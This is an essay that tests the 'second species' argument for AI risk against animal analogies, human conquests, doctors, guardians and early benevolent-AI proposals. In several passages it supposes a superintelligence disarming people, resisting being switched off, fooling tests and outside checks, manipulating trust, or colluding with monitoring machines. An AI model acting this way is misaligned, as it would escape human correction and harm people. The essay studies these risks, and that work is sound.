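The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a short argument for worrying about AI in a 2024 essay, under the heading "When species meet". The premise is that AI systems with general abilities would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight" but likes it as an intuition pump, an example that makes a conclusion feel plausible without proving it. A footnote suggests the further step that if superintelligent machines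 pursued goals that conflicted with human interests, people could not stop them. Most of the dispute is about whether they would pursue such goals.

Carlsmith also regrets that the argument presents a new kind of mind only as a rival, and compares two documentaries about people who sought out wild animals. In one, a diver slowly befriends an octopus. In the other, Timothy Treadwell spends thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears and says he would die for them. In 2003 a bear kills and eats him and his girlfriend. Both men approached the animals with affection, but Treadwell, unlike the diver, was weaker than the animals he approached, and his affection did not protect him.

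AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the argument that humans usually prevail when they and other animals want the same land because humans are more cognitively capable. If machines surpass humans in this respect, the argument goes, humans will lose control of the future. The page also lists objections. Elephants are much cleverer than moths but do not dominate them, and calculators are better than anyone at arithmetic but have no power over people. Humans may also owe their position to the knowledge they share and store rather than to the ability of any one brain.

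The last objection is the best, since a person alone in a forest is no match for a gorilla. But it gives people little reason to feel safe, because developers train language models on an enormous amount of that stored knowledge. A machine would not have to spend thousands of years accumulating its own.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that comparisons with animals depict people as helpless without showing which of a machine's abilities would make them so. Someone who uses these comparisons has to explain what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who oppose it. *AI risk*, an older essay, suggests that a machine might get rich on the stock market, take over computers by hacking, or make itself so useful that people came to depend on it. If any of these worked, the machine would have power over people, but it might use that power in any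 of the ways people use theirs over animals.

### Gorillas

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the comparison famous in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes a passage in which he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's *gorilla problem* is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

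The problem can arise without hostility. Hardly anybody hates gorillas, yet armed conflict, deforestation and mining are shrinking the habitat of Grauer's gorilla, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reintroduced Grauer's gorilla is raising baby in Central African national park* (2026). This animal, one of two subspecies of the eastern gorilla, lives only in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The article gives population estimates of 16,900 in 1994 and 3,800 in 2015. Newer surveys found more gorillas. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports a decline of roughly 60% over about twenty years, with fewer than 7,000 left. Gorillas breed too slowly for the population to have nearly doubled since 2015, so the earlier estimate was probably too low.

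Hunters and traffickers harm gorillas on purpose, but many other people contribute to the harm without ever thinking about gorillas. Mines in the region produce coltan, an ore used in phones, and miners who live in the forest hunt there for food. Someone who buys a phone in Berlin may add to the demand for coltan while being as indifferent to the gorillas as the builder was to the ants.

Mountain gorillas, the other subspecies, have done much better. They live in two places, the Virunga volcanoes and the forest of Bwindi and neighbouring Sarambwe. CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) gives the earlier counts, and Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s last remaining population* gives the latest complete counts.

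| | 1981 | 2010–11 | 2015–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virunga volcanoes | 242 | 480 | 604 |
| Bwindi and Sarambwe | – | 400 | 459 |
| Total | – | 880 | 1,063 |

The exact number of mountain gorillas is uncertain. The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*, for instance, puts the Virunga figure for 2010 at 458. But the population has clearly grown, and a Ugandan official says in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) that preliminary results from a new census show further growth.

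The Conversation attributes the increase in Virunga to constant monitoring and to vets who remove snares and treat respiratory disease. Senckenberg also credits law enforcement and cooperation between governments, and warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. It gives mountain gorillas a recovery score of only 25%, where 100% would mean healthy populations throughout their natural range. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026) reports that Bwindi's forest is not growing along with its gorilla population.

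People protect mountain gorillas partly because they like them. Tara Stoinski, who heads the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, says in National Geographic's *Gorilles des montagnes* that one reason the public loves gorillas is that they resemble us. People also protect them for money. The head of a conservation programme says in allAfrica's *Uganda* that gorillas may bring in more revenue than any other animal in the parks, and Xinhua reports that nearby villages receive a share. But the tourists who provide this money also bring diseases, which gorillas catch easily because they are so closely related to us, and some guides herd the gorillas to spots that suit the tourists.

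Grauer's gorillas look much like mountain gorillas, so appearance cannot explain why only mountain gorillas have recovered. The difference is probably that Uganda and Rwanda have had years of peace, working parks and paying visitors, while eastern Congo has had war. Even in eastern Congo, Senckenberg reports stable numbers in two areas where local communities manage the forest.

To remove a snare from a gorilla, a vet usually has to sedate the animal with a dart, which must feel like an attack. Yet 418 of the 604 gorillas in Virunga belonged to groups that had grown used to people, so long experience can overcome fear even when the weaker party understands almost nothing of what the stronger one is doing.

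Mountain gorillas are a conservation success. But a superintelligence that treated us as well as we treat them would keep about a thousand people in two parks and use the rest of the Earth for something else. It might also mistreat others to protect us. Some of the gorillas live in Bwindi, a forest that Uganda made a national park in 1991, evicting the Batwa, hunter-gatherers who had lived there for generations.

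### Dogs

Dogs descend from wolves and have lived with people for at least 14,000 years. Nobody knows exactly how this began, but an experiment with foxes shows how fast breeding can change an animal's attitude to people. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. His team let fewer than one in twenty males and about one in five females reproduce. According to his colleague Lyudmila Trut, 18% of the pups in the tenth generation whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, and 35% did so by the twentieth. His first foxes came from fur farms, where people had already bred them for decades, so wild foxes might have changed more slowly.

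There is good evidence that dogs become attached to people. In 1998 József Topál and colleagues tested 51 dogs with a procedure that psychologists use on infants, in which a stranger comes into the room and the familiar adult leaves and returns. The dogs played and explored more with their owner present and tended to wait by the door when the owner was gone. In a later study by the same group, young wolves behaved much the same toward the person who had raised them by hand as toward a stranger. Miho Nagasawa and colleagues reported in 2015 that oxytocin, a hormone that can start maternal behaviour in rats, rose more in dogs and owners who gazed at each other for longer, but they did not find this in wolves.

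Dogs trust people, so they are a counterexample to the general rule that a weaker party will see a far more capable one as an enemy. But people bred this trust into dogs, so it does not show that people treat them well. In an experiment by Márta Gácsi and colleagues, dogs in rescue centres grew attached to a stranger after three ten-minute meetings. A superintelligence might also find it easier to make people trusting than to deserve their trust.

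Even much-loved dogs have little say in their lives. Breeders have given bulldogs such large heads and narrow hips that vets delivered more than 80% of litters by caesarean, according to a British survey published in 2010. Most American owners have their dogs sterilised, while Norwegian law forbids it without a good reason. American shelters killed about 330,000 dogs in 2024, according to the ASPCA, an animal welfare charity. Most dogs do well only as long as somebody wants them, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a similar reason for not wanting to be a machine's pet.

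People's feelings about dogs also differ from place to place and change over time. South Korean farmers raised dogs for meat, but in January 2024 parliament voted to ban the trade from 2027. By then far more South Koreans had a dog at home, though dogs themselves had not changed.

### Farm animals

Farm animals depend on people as completely as dogs do, and people get far more use from them. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that livestock make up about 60% of the mass of all mammals and wild mammals 4%. Measured by numbers alone, chickens are the most successful birds on Earth. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about 75 billion of them chickens, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations.

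Many modern meat chickens grow too heavy for their legs. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks the older breed averaged 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg. Toby Knowles and colleagues examined British meat chickens at about 40 days old and found that 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all.

Lame birds were an unintended result of farmers' efforts to produce cheap meat, and lameness cost the farmers too little to make them stop. This is the best evidence in the animal cases for the Smithian part of the claim, since a farmer who gives each bird more space has to charge more than the neighbours. Laws can change that if they bind all the competitors. When the European Union banned bare wire cages for laying hens in 2012, no farmer there could legally undercut the others by using such cages. But the law is often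 weak. Animals are property, as Singularity Weblog points out, and American officials do not apply the federal law on humane slaughter to chickens.

A superintelligence probably wouldn't want people for their meat. But it might want something else from them, and that could be worse for them than being ignored, as it is for farmed chickens. For example, a machine whose goal was to collect human approval could keep billions of people in whatever conditions produced the most approval with the fewest resources.

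### Ants

People feel less affection for ants than for dogs, and give them less attention than they give chickens. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or some 2.5 million for every person. Nearly all of them live and die without anyone noticing. When people destroy a nest, they seldom feel any ill will toward the ants.

Ants have survived this treatment because they are tiny, breed fast and need little that people want. They have even survived deliberate attack. In 1957 the United States began a campaign to eradicate the imported fire ant, and aircraft later spread poison over millions of acres. The poison also killed ants that competed with the fire ant, which now occupies more land than it did in 1957. People would find it harder to survive such treatment by a superintelligence, because they are large, breed slowly and live on much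 of the best land.

People do help some ants. German law protects red wood ants, which eat forest pests, and volunteers there dig up nests that are in the way of building work and move them to safety. In Germany, the builder with the digger would have had to wait until volunteers had moved the nest.

### Why the outcomes differ

| | What people want from them | Whether they occupy land people want | What usually happens |
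|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dogs | Company and some work | No | Good care, while someone wants them |
| Farm chickens | Meat and eggs | No, farmers house them | Huge numbers and short, often painful lives |
| Mountain gorillas | Tourist revenue and a sense of kinship | Yes | Small but growing numbers under guard |
| Ants | Almost nothing | Sometimes | Neglect, or destruction when they are in the way |

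People keep useful species in existence, but whether the animals live well depends on what people use them for. A dog is better company if it is healthy and happy, so its interests and its owner's largely coincide, whereas a chicken can be profitable even when it is miserable.

We sympathize more with animals that resemble us, but the resemblance can also make them useful in ways that harm them. American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV because their bodies are so similar to ours. The US National Institutes of Health decided to stop supporting such research only in 2015, after years of protest from people who saw the similarity as a reason to leave chimpanzees alone.

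Among animals that people have no quarrel with, competition for land does the most damage. Sentiment and law can limit it, as in Bwindi, but people made the laws and can repeal them, and the animals can't enforce any rule against us. Of all the explanations, affection would apply best to a superintelligence, because it requires nothing from the weaker party.

### Bees and whales

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez thinks that people who worry about AI pay too much attention to conquest. In nature, he argues, powerful creatures with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys.

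His main example involves a much larger gap. He imagines bees in 10,000 BC writing papers about the danger from humans. The bees would have been right that humans might one day wipe them out, but would have overrated the risk if they overlooked pollination, which gives people a strong reason to keep bees alive. He is replying to Bostrom's fable, in which sparrows plan to raise an owl as their servant without first working out how to tame it. He suggests that a superintelligence might find unexpected uses for people, such as training its robots or teaching it about emotions.

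He also argues, more generally, that greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one. Ability alone therefore gives no reason to expect more catastrophes from a superintelligence than from the relationships we already know.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers conquest from the capability gap alone, but the example of bees supports it less than it seems to. American beekeepers lost more than half their colonies in the year to April 2025, and they make up for such losses by splitting the surviving colonies. They have kept up the supply of honeybees because honeybees are useful, but this gives any particular hive little security. The rusty patched bumblebee, a wild species, is also a pollinator, yet it has disappeared from most of its range, and the United States listed it as endangered in 2017.

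Brennan-Marquez's examples of avoidance and indifference include jellyfish and plankton. He is right that such harmless relationships vastly outnumber harmful ones, but most of those species live in the sea, where people do not farm or build. A better sample would be species whose living space people wanted, and many of those have done badly. He accepts that rainforest plants and animals have suffered from human indifference, and that people could suffer in the same way if a machine's goals required it.

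Greater ability also doesn't make every action easier by the same amount. For centuries whalers mostly left blue whales alone, because they swam too fast for sailing ships and their bodies sank. That long record of peaceful coexistence, still intact in 1850, did not mean the whales would be safe once whalers could catch them. Steam-powered boats and exploding harpoons removed both obstacles in the second half of the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, whalers killed more than 300,000 blue whales in the Southern Hemisphere, and by the time governments protected them, well under 1% of the Antarctic population remained.

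### Their chimpanzees

A more hopeful suggestion is that a superintelligence would feel some kinship with people. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a forum essay, argues that a system with enough capability and broad enough knowledge of the world would see humans as its forerunners, somewhat as we see chimpanzees, and that shared conversations and memories would strengthen the bond. It also predicts that such a system would want to preserve itself, and so would want to preserve humans too if it identified with them.

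Readers replied that chimpanzees do not have many rights. The essay's author pointed to Jane Goodall, who spent her life studying chimpanzees and speaking up for them. But, as one reader answered, Goodall's intelligence was not what made her unusual, and the best mathematicians do not regularly become conservationists. The author replied that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, while a superintelligence could care about much more.

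Limited attention explains some human neglect. Someone who learned how phones affect gorillas might buy fewer phones. But a forest cannot be both a mine and a home for gorillas, however much attention its owner has. Another reader made this point about values, arguing that people care more about other things than about chimpanzees and would trade the chimpanzees' welfare for those things.

Identifying with others also doesn't reliably lead to kindness. People identify with other people and still murder them, and a machine could care about us while regarding us as entirely separate from itself. One reader concluded that identification is neither necessary nor sufficient for kindness, and that developers should work directly on getting a machine to care. That seems right, though a machine that learned to see itself in us might be easier to teach.

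A comment on the essay quotes a related proposal from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans. His reason is that minds naturally model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves. An AI that cared about all sentient life would also care about chickens. It might close chicken farms, and many people would then see it as hostile because it cared more about chickens than they do.

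### How far the comparison holds

People are building AI on purpose, whereas the ancestors of gorillas produced ours by chance, as the Taipei Times (2024) says in its account of the gorilla problem. People can choose what to train a machine on, test it and decide not to release it, while gorillas had no such control over our origins. This is a strong advantage if people know how to give a machine the values they intend and take the time to do it. If they don't, having built the machine won't help them.

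Our ancestors also hunted animals. Singularity Weblog observes that killing and exploiting other species helped them reproduce, and that this shaped our moral intuitions. A machine would have no such history, so human cruelty to animals may make us too pessimistic about how it would treat us. But it would also lack the parental feelings that puppies and infant gorillas stir in us.

Unlike animals, people can explain what they want and keep or break a bargain, which makes them more useful partners than the ants in Grace's example. The same abilities also make people more dangerous. They might switch a machine off or build a second one to oppose it, whereas a gorilla cannot sabotage a mine or build a rival to humanity. A superintelligence would therefore have more reason to bargain with people than we have to bargain with gorillas, but also more reason to disarm people first.

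People might not foresee how a superintelligence could harm them. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans could make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons. People can at least ask how a superintelligence could make them extinct, and a clever machine might be good at answering. A reader of *AI risk* noted that humans explain simple wishes to dogs far better than fish could explain anything to an amoeba, so a superintelligence might be better still at making itself clear to us. Another replied that nobody will ever explain most of human life to a dog. A superintelligence could probably tell us what it was doing, but we might have to trust its account of why.

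Human concern for animals has also changed quickly. Britain passed its first national law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. The mountain gorilla's scientific name, *beringei*, honours Robert von Beringe, a German officer who shot two of them in 1902. Rangers in Virunga have since died protecting mountain gorillas. The gorillas did not force this change, so a powerful species can come to care about a weaker one without being made to.

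But the harm people do to animals has grown along with their sympathy for them. People killed fewer than 7 billion chickens in 1961 and now kill more than ten times as many each year, although the human population has not even tripled. Sympathy also came late for the gorillas. Nearly eighty years after von Beringe's expedition, the Virunga population had fallen to 242, and it could easily have died out before enough people cared.

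## Unequal power between people: conquest, medicine and guardianship

People also have great power over other people, who have the same kind of mind. An invader may have better weapons than a villager, and a doctor knows more medicine than a patient, but neither has a superior kind of mind. If the stronger party behaves terribly in some of these cases and well in others, something other than intelligence must explain the difference.

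### The Chatham Islands

The Moriori have lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of New Zealand, for about 600 years. According to their own account in the New Zealand Government's *Moriori Deed of Settlement Historical Claims*, a spiritual leader named Nunuku stopped a war between two related groups and forbade killing. All nine tribes kept this law. Men could still fight with wooden staffs but had to stop at first blood. In a ceremony for young men, a father took the old weapons down from the altar, explained that they could kill a person, and had his son put them back.

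In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, reached the Chatham Islands in two trips on a ship they had seized in Wellington. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, reports that neighbours with muskets had earlier driven them south from their own land. They chose the islands after a man who had been there told them that food was plentiful and that the inhabitants, the Moriori, had no weapons and did not know how to fight. Most of the first group were ill when they landed, and the Moriori nursed them back to health.

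When the newcomers began walking across the land to claim it, about 1,000 Moriori men met for three days to decide what to do. Te Ara's *The British* recounts that the younger men wanted to fight and argued that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods. The council decided to offer peace and share the land. The invaders killed about 300 people, roughly one in six, and enslaved the rest.

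At least 2,000 Moriori lived on the islands before Europeans arrived in 1791. Diseases brought by sealers had reduced them to between 1,600 and 1,700 by 1835, and by 1862 only 101 were left. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, some of them from disease. The deaths and survivors total 1,662, which fits the estimates for 1835 if there were few births. The captors forbade Moriori to marry or have children.

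The two peoples had the same Polynesian ancestors, and the result can be explained without a difference in intelligence. The invaders had guns and long experience of war, and they were willing to kill, which the other people had decided not to do.

No outside authority stopped the invaders either. Some outsiders were strong enough to defeat them, but did not come to help the Moriori. In 1839 a French warship burned the invaders' settlements after they fought a French whaling crew. Britain annexed the islands to New Zealand in 1842. The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* acknowledges that the Crown knew then that the Moriori were slaves and did nothing to help them until the late 1850s. A magistrate proclaimed their release in 1863. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, found that the government could have intervened and that many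 people died because it did not, according to the Tribunal's newsletter, *Te Manutukutuku* (2001).

When a court considered the islands in 1870, it gave more than 97% of the land to the invading tribes, largely because they had conquered it before 1840. Toenga, one of the invaders, testified: "I took possession of the land & also the people." He spoke of following custom and expressed no hatred of the Moriori, whom he regarded as part of the property. Boast (2010), in *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court*, suggests that the Moriori might have done much better with a lawyer, though there were none on the islands.

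This history gives some support to the Darwinian part of the claim. Bostrom suggested that a moral code could restrain competition if everyone shared and enforced it, and Nunuku's law did so among the Moriori for about five hundred years. It failed when people who did not share it arrived, driven from their home by better-armed rivals. But the Moriori first took the newcomers for guests, so in this case the weaker side saw less hostility than there was.

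The descendants of the Moriori do not regard themselves as a conquered people, because their ancestors kept the covenant. The Moriori trust has about 2,000 registered members, and Boast notes that the common belief that the Moriori are extinct is unfounded.

### Precedents for a takeover

A recent forum essay uses history to argue that more capable newcomers tend to take control and that the people already there cannot undo it. Its examples include the Spanish in Mexico and Peru, the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, the Normans in England and the European states that divided Africa. It also lists many hired soldiers who turned on their employers, such as Rome's Praetorian Guard, which murdered one emperor and auctioned the throne to another.

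The essay chose its examples because they ended badly. A writer could easily find fifteen conquests to describe whether 90 or 20 of every 100 such encounters ended in conquest. The list is therefore enough to support the claim that a takeover "may" happen, but not that one "will probably" happen, because it doesn't show how often takeovers occur.

Cases the essay leaves out are easy to find. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in the 1520s, and Portugal later paid rent for its settlement at Macau. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896, while European powers were dividing up Africa. In 1527 most of the Pope's hired Swiss guards died defending him while he escaped. After 1945 the United States had almost complete power over Japan, and in 1952 it gave most of that power back.

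A fairer method is to define a class of cases first and then count all the outcomes. Freitas-Groff (2023) collects such classes for AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, but acknowledges that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Choosing the class still takes judgement, because counting only armed expeditions gives a far higher rate of conquest than also counting traders, missionaries and refugees.

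A defender of the essay could answer that Ethiopia had modern rifles and that no one will have anything comparable against a superintelligence. That is a good reason to think a superintelligence could take control if it tried. But Cortés went to Mexico for gold and land, so his success isn't evidence of what a newcomer that wants neither would do. The essay's case that a superintelligence would try rests on the argument from convergent instrumental goals, and history adds little to it.

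Its most useful warning is about people who let a stronger party inside their defences and rely on rules to restrain it. Most patients are right to do much the same when they let a surgeon put them to sleep.

### Doctors

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a market can work when the buyer cannot judge the product. People who buy bread every day soon learn which baker is good, but few people are seriously ill often enough to learn which surgeon is. Patients cannot try out an operation beforehand, and even afterwards they may not know whether the doctor did well, since some people recover despite bad treatment and others die despite good treatment. The doctor knows far more about the treatment than the patient does, and both are aware of this.

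If patients paid according to how much a treatment helped them, they would not need to understand it, because poor care would cost the doctor money. But doctors may be unwilling to bear that risk, and hardly anyone could buy insurance against failed treatment. Arrow argued that trust developed as a substitute. People expect doctors to give advice without regard to their own income and to treat patients according to need. A doctor who haggled or advertised would seem to be after money, so doctors avoided both. In return, patients let doctors make decisions that they would make for themselves in any other purchase.

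Arrow did not think trust was enough. A patient "cannot completely enforce standards of care", so society also requires doctors to have a licence and years of training. In footnotes, he credited colleagues with pointing out that a second opinion gives some protection, at a price, and that a licence guarantees that doctors were once trained but not that they are still good.

Doctors respond to money despite their professional duty. In 1997 Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, merged 210 payment areas into 89. This raised doctors' fees in some places and lowered them in others, for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb compared these places in a 2014 study and found that a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3% more care. The response was much stronger for treatments that can wait, such as cataract surgery, than for less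 discretionary ones. The extra care had little measurable effect on patients' health, though the estimate was imprecise.

The capability gap matters too. In a 2016 study, Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi found that mothers who were doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean than similar mothers who were not. Only about a quarter of the difference came from their choice of hospital and obstetrician. The researchers also compared California hospitals where obstetricians had different financial incentives. The incentives strongly affected how often other women had caesareans, but had little effect on patients who were doctors. Obstetricians were presumably equally conscientious with both groups, but the patients who were doctors could tell whether the operation was necessary.

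These are modest distortions, and most patients benefit greatly from doctors they could never check. In the worst cases, though, trust protects the abuser. The official inquiry found that Harold Shipman, a popular family doctor near Manchester, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. In 1998 a doctor at a neighbouring practice noticed how many of Shipman's patients were dying and raised the alarm. The police investigated, found nothing and dropped the case, and Shipman killed three more people. He was caught after forging the will of a patient whose daughter was a solicitor. The doctor knew enough to see that the number of deaths was odd, and the daughter knew what a genuine will should look like, though neither woman was better at medicine than Shipman.

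### Guardians

Some people cannot choose a doctor or ask for a second opinion. If dementia or a brain injury leaves an adult unable to make decisions, a court can appoint a guardian to make them. Depending on the order, the guardian may decide where the person lives, what treatment they get and how to spend their money. The person, called a ward, may lose the right to sign contracts, and so may be unable to hire a lawyer to complain.

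The law makes the guardian a *fiduciary*, someone with a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person. Under a model law that several American states have adopted, guardians should make the decision the ward would have made, if they can work out what that is and it would not cause unreasonable harm. Otherwise they must act in the ward's best interest.

Judges cannot read a guardian's mind, so the law also forbids some situations in which a fiduciary might be tempted. The classic English case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. He may have been honest, and the child could not have had the lease anyway. The court still made him hand over the lease and the profits, because if trustees could benefit from a refusal, few would try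 hard to get a renewal.

Courts supervise guardians mainly through paperwork. A guardian who manages money normally has to list the ward's property and submit accounts every year, and may have to buy a bond that repays the ward if money disappears. A judge can send someone to visit the ward, order repayment or dismiss the guardian, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, reported hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and theft by guardians over twenty years. In 20 cases it examined in detail, guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 victims. Courts had failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment in 12 of these cases, and had appointed people with criminal convictions or serious money problems in 6. Investigators also sought certification as guardians in four states using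 two invented applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's social security number. They obtained certification or met the requirements for it in all four.

Investigators chose the 20 cases because abuse had occurred, so the cases have the same weakness as the forum essay's examples. In 2016 the same office concluded that nobody knew how common abuse by guardians was, because courts did not keep adequate records. Many guardians are devoted relatives, and some, though nobody knows how many, would look after the ward just as well with no court involved.

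### Conscience and detection

Conscience and supervision can both keep a guardian from stealing, and invented figures can help separate their effects. Suppose a guardian could steal $50,000 but would lose $500,000 in repayments, fines and earnings if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the expected penalty is $100,000, so even a guardian with no conscience has reason to stay honest. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is only $25,000, so the theft is profitable unless betraying the ward would trouble the guardian as much as losing another $25,000. If there is no chance of getting caught, the ward is protected only by the guardian's conscience, as an infant alone with its mother is protected only by hers.

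A wider capability gap lowers the chance of detection, because outsiders have to understand enough to notice that something is wrong. It also lowers the penalty if the stronger party can resist punishment. Both would fall towards zero for a superintelligence more capable than every outsider. Restraint that depends on conscience need not weaken, but people would have to get that conscience right beforehand.

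Some supervision might still be possible. Shipman's neighbour was another doctor, and other machines could watch a superintelligence in the same way, provided they did not side with it. People can also check some kinds of work that they could not do themselves. An auditor can find missing money without being able to run the business, and patients can tell whether they see better after a cataract operation. But these checks work only when people know what a good result looks like. Shipman's patients often died at home in old age, so their deaths looked normal.

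Rules like the one in *Keech v Sandford* would also help, since they don't require anyone to judge motives. A court can forbid a trustee to take a lease because leases are visible and obviously valuable. But to write such a rule for a superintelligence, someone would have to foresee which acquisitions were dangerous, and some might be things nobody yet knew were valuable.

Governments are the closest human example of a party that no outsider can punish. In the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the Crown promised protection, but no one could force it to protect the Moriori, who wrote letters and petitions from the 1850s onwards. The government eventually let a tribunal examine its conduct, admitted that it had broken the treaty, apologised and returned some land. This is evidence that a much stronger party can correct itself without being defeated. But the apology came in 2020, more than 150 years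 after the first petitions, and the government answered to voters, which a superintelligence might not do.

### A duty of loyalty for machines

Several writers want to extend fiduciary duties to technology. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online companies should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers, because they know so much about people who know little about them. In 2020 the physicist Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued for "AI loyalty", under which an AI adviser would put its user's interests first and reveal any conflict of interest, such as a commission on the hotel it recommends.

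The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin in 2019 that company directors already owe a duty to shareholders. If a company makes its money from advertising that works against its users, its directors cannot be loyal to both users and shareholders. An AI adviser owned by such a company would have the same divided loyalty. *Keech v Sandford* suggests forbidding the commission altogether, a stricter remedy than disclosure.

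AI systems are easier to test than human guardians. An inspector can give thousands of copies of a system invented clients and see whether it cheats any of them, much as the American investigators used invented applicants. The test is less reliable if the system can tell invented clients from real ones.

The AI researcher John Nay tested in 2023 whether language models could recognise a breach of fiduciary duty in situations drawn from court opinions. A model from 2020 was right 27% of the time, and one from late 2022 78% of the time. A machine has to know what loyalty requires before it can be loyal, but this knowledge doesn't ensure loyalty, since dishonest guardians usually have it too.

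Like plans for peace with AI through contracts, all these proposals assume that a court can discover a breach and penalize it. That is reasonable while the duty falls on a company, which has money to lose and can change or withdraw its product. Such a duty would be a useful protection against companies that build disloyal machines on purpose. But if a company loses control of a superintelligence, fining the company will not change what the machine does.

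## A machine designed to be benevolent

A machine that cared about people would restrain itself, even if nobody were strong enough to restrain it through courts and contracts. It would be the most direct counterexample to the claim that a superintelligence must seem hostile, because the counterexample wouldn't rely on an analogy with mothers or doctors. Nobody has built such a machine, so the dispute is about whether anyone could.

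### Selfishness as an extra part

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is an early plan for a benevolent machine. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the machine being stupid or misinformed, since these would fail as it learned.

Yudkowsky and the forum essay *the selfish machine* both trace selfishness to natural selection, which acts mainly on individuals and so produced instincts centred on the word "I". A mind with a different origin has no such instincts unless someone adds them. Yudkowsky writes that if you pointed at a young AI of this kind and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it. It would still maintain its own hardware, as people maintain a computer they need for work, but it would not count its own welfare as a reason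 for anything.

Yudkowsky applies this to the fear that power corrupts. Suppose four equally able people want to lead a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks, and nobody supports him. The second wants to help but expects to do no better than anyone else, so she has little to promise. The third wants the perks and lies about it, but her neighbours are good at spotting liars. The fourth sincerely wants to help and sincerely overestimates how much he can do, and he wins. Selection therefore favours people who believe in their own good intentions while they gather power. Yudkowsky argues that a machine without this ancestry is about as likely to develop a bias towards a tadpole as towards itself.

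He also answers an argument in the style of Adam Smith, that selfish machines trading with one another would outperform a community of friendly ones. If giving more resources to the best thinkers gets good results, friendly machines can do that too. They can also cooperate in ways that selfish machines can't, for example when one of them has to give something up permanently. This reply is sound on how machines organise their work, but it doesn't account for the resources that friendly machines would spend looking after people and selfish ones would not.

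The argument removes ego as a cause of hostility, but the machine that computes digits of pi still has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Yudkowsky was also writing about a machine whose goals programmers would deliberately design. Developers now train models on human writing, where selfishness is common, so a model might learn some of it.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Three years before that plan, Yudkowsky had opposed building goodwill into AI. In a December 1998 message to Bostrom, he proposed leaving moral questions to the superintelligences, since whatever moral reasoning was correct would bind them too. If it did not, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying (Yudkowsky, 1998, *Singularity*).

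Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked. He thought a clever enough mind might recognise what was good, but whether it acted on this would depend on how much it cared. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives that placed a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that if the designers defined "human" too rigidly, the machine might keep people alive for ever and forbid them even the changes they needed to relieve their boredom. Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good" and how they intended to apply them.

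Bostrom had the stronger argument in this exchange, and Yudkowsky later agreed that he had been wrong. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he explains that he had thought any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it, and had never noticed that this was an assumption.

Even in 2001, Yudkowsky recommended friendly design largely as a precaution. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he still doubted that a superintelligence could turn everything within reach into paperclips. He stopped doubting it while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any mind involved. The story led him to think of intelligence as machinery that steers the future towards whatever goal someone has put into it. He then concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled space with general-purpose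 tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

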